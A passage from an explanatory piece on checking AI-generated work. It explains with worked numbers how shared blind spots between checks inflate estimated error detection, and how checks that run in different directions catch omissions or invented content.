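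The objection is right about which errors remain. In the example, the highlighter did not mark 18 of the 26 errors that get through. Telling the user to pay more attention to unmarked passages would partly defeat the purpose of the tool. It would be better to state what the tool does not check. A message such as "We confirmed that these cases exist, but not that they support the argument" is more useful to a lawyer than a green tick because it identifies what is left to check.

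### Independent and shared blind spots

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI system's work contains 100 errors, and each check catches 70 of them. If the checks are independent, the second catches 21 of the 30 that the first missed, which brings the total to 91. A third check brings it to about 97.

Now suppose that no check can detect 20 of the errors, perhaps because they concern a document that none of the checks uses. Each check still catches 70 errors, which is 87.5% of the 80 detectable ones. A second check catches 87.5% of the 10 detectable errors that the first missed, which brings the total to about 79.

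| Number of checks | Errors caught if checks are independent | Errors caught if 20 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 91 | 79 |
| 3 | 97 | 80 |

A company that tested each check separately would measure the same 70% in both cases. It might multiply the miss rates and conclude that only 9 errors get past two checks, when more than twice as many do.

Comparing what the two checks find does not reveal the problem either. One common method estimates the total number of errors by multiplying the number each check caught and dividing by the number both caught. With independent checks, both would catch 49 errors, and 70 × 70 / 49 gives the correct total of 100. With the shared blind spot, both would catch about 61, and the formula gives 80. The company would believe that about one error remained, when there were 21. To find the other 20, it would need planted errors of that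 kind or an expert with access to the missing document.

People and machines can also share blind spots, which may be one reason Anthropic's testers added almost nothing to the classifier. Two AI models trained on similar data may repeat the same false claim, so asking a second model the same question is probably a weaker check than giving it a source the first did not use.

A second check is more independent if it uses different information or works in a different direction. Suppose an AI summary of a lease leaves out a ban on pets. A checker that traces each sentence of the summary back to the lease will find them all correct, and so will a tenant who follows the links. A checker that starts from the lease and looks for each clause in the summary will find the omission, but it could miss a clause that the summary invented, which the first checker would catch.
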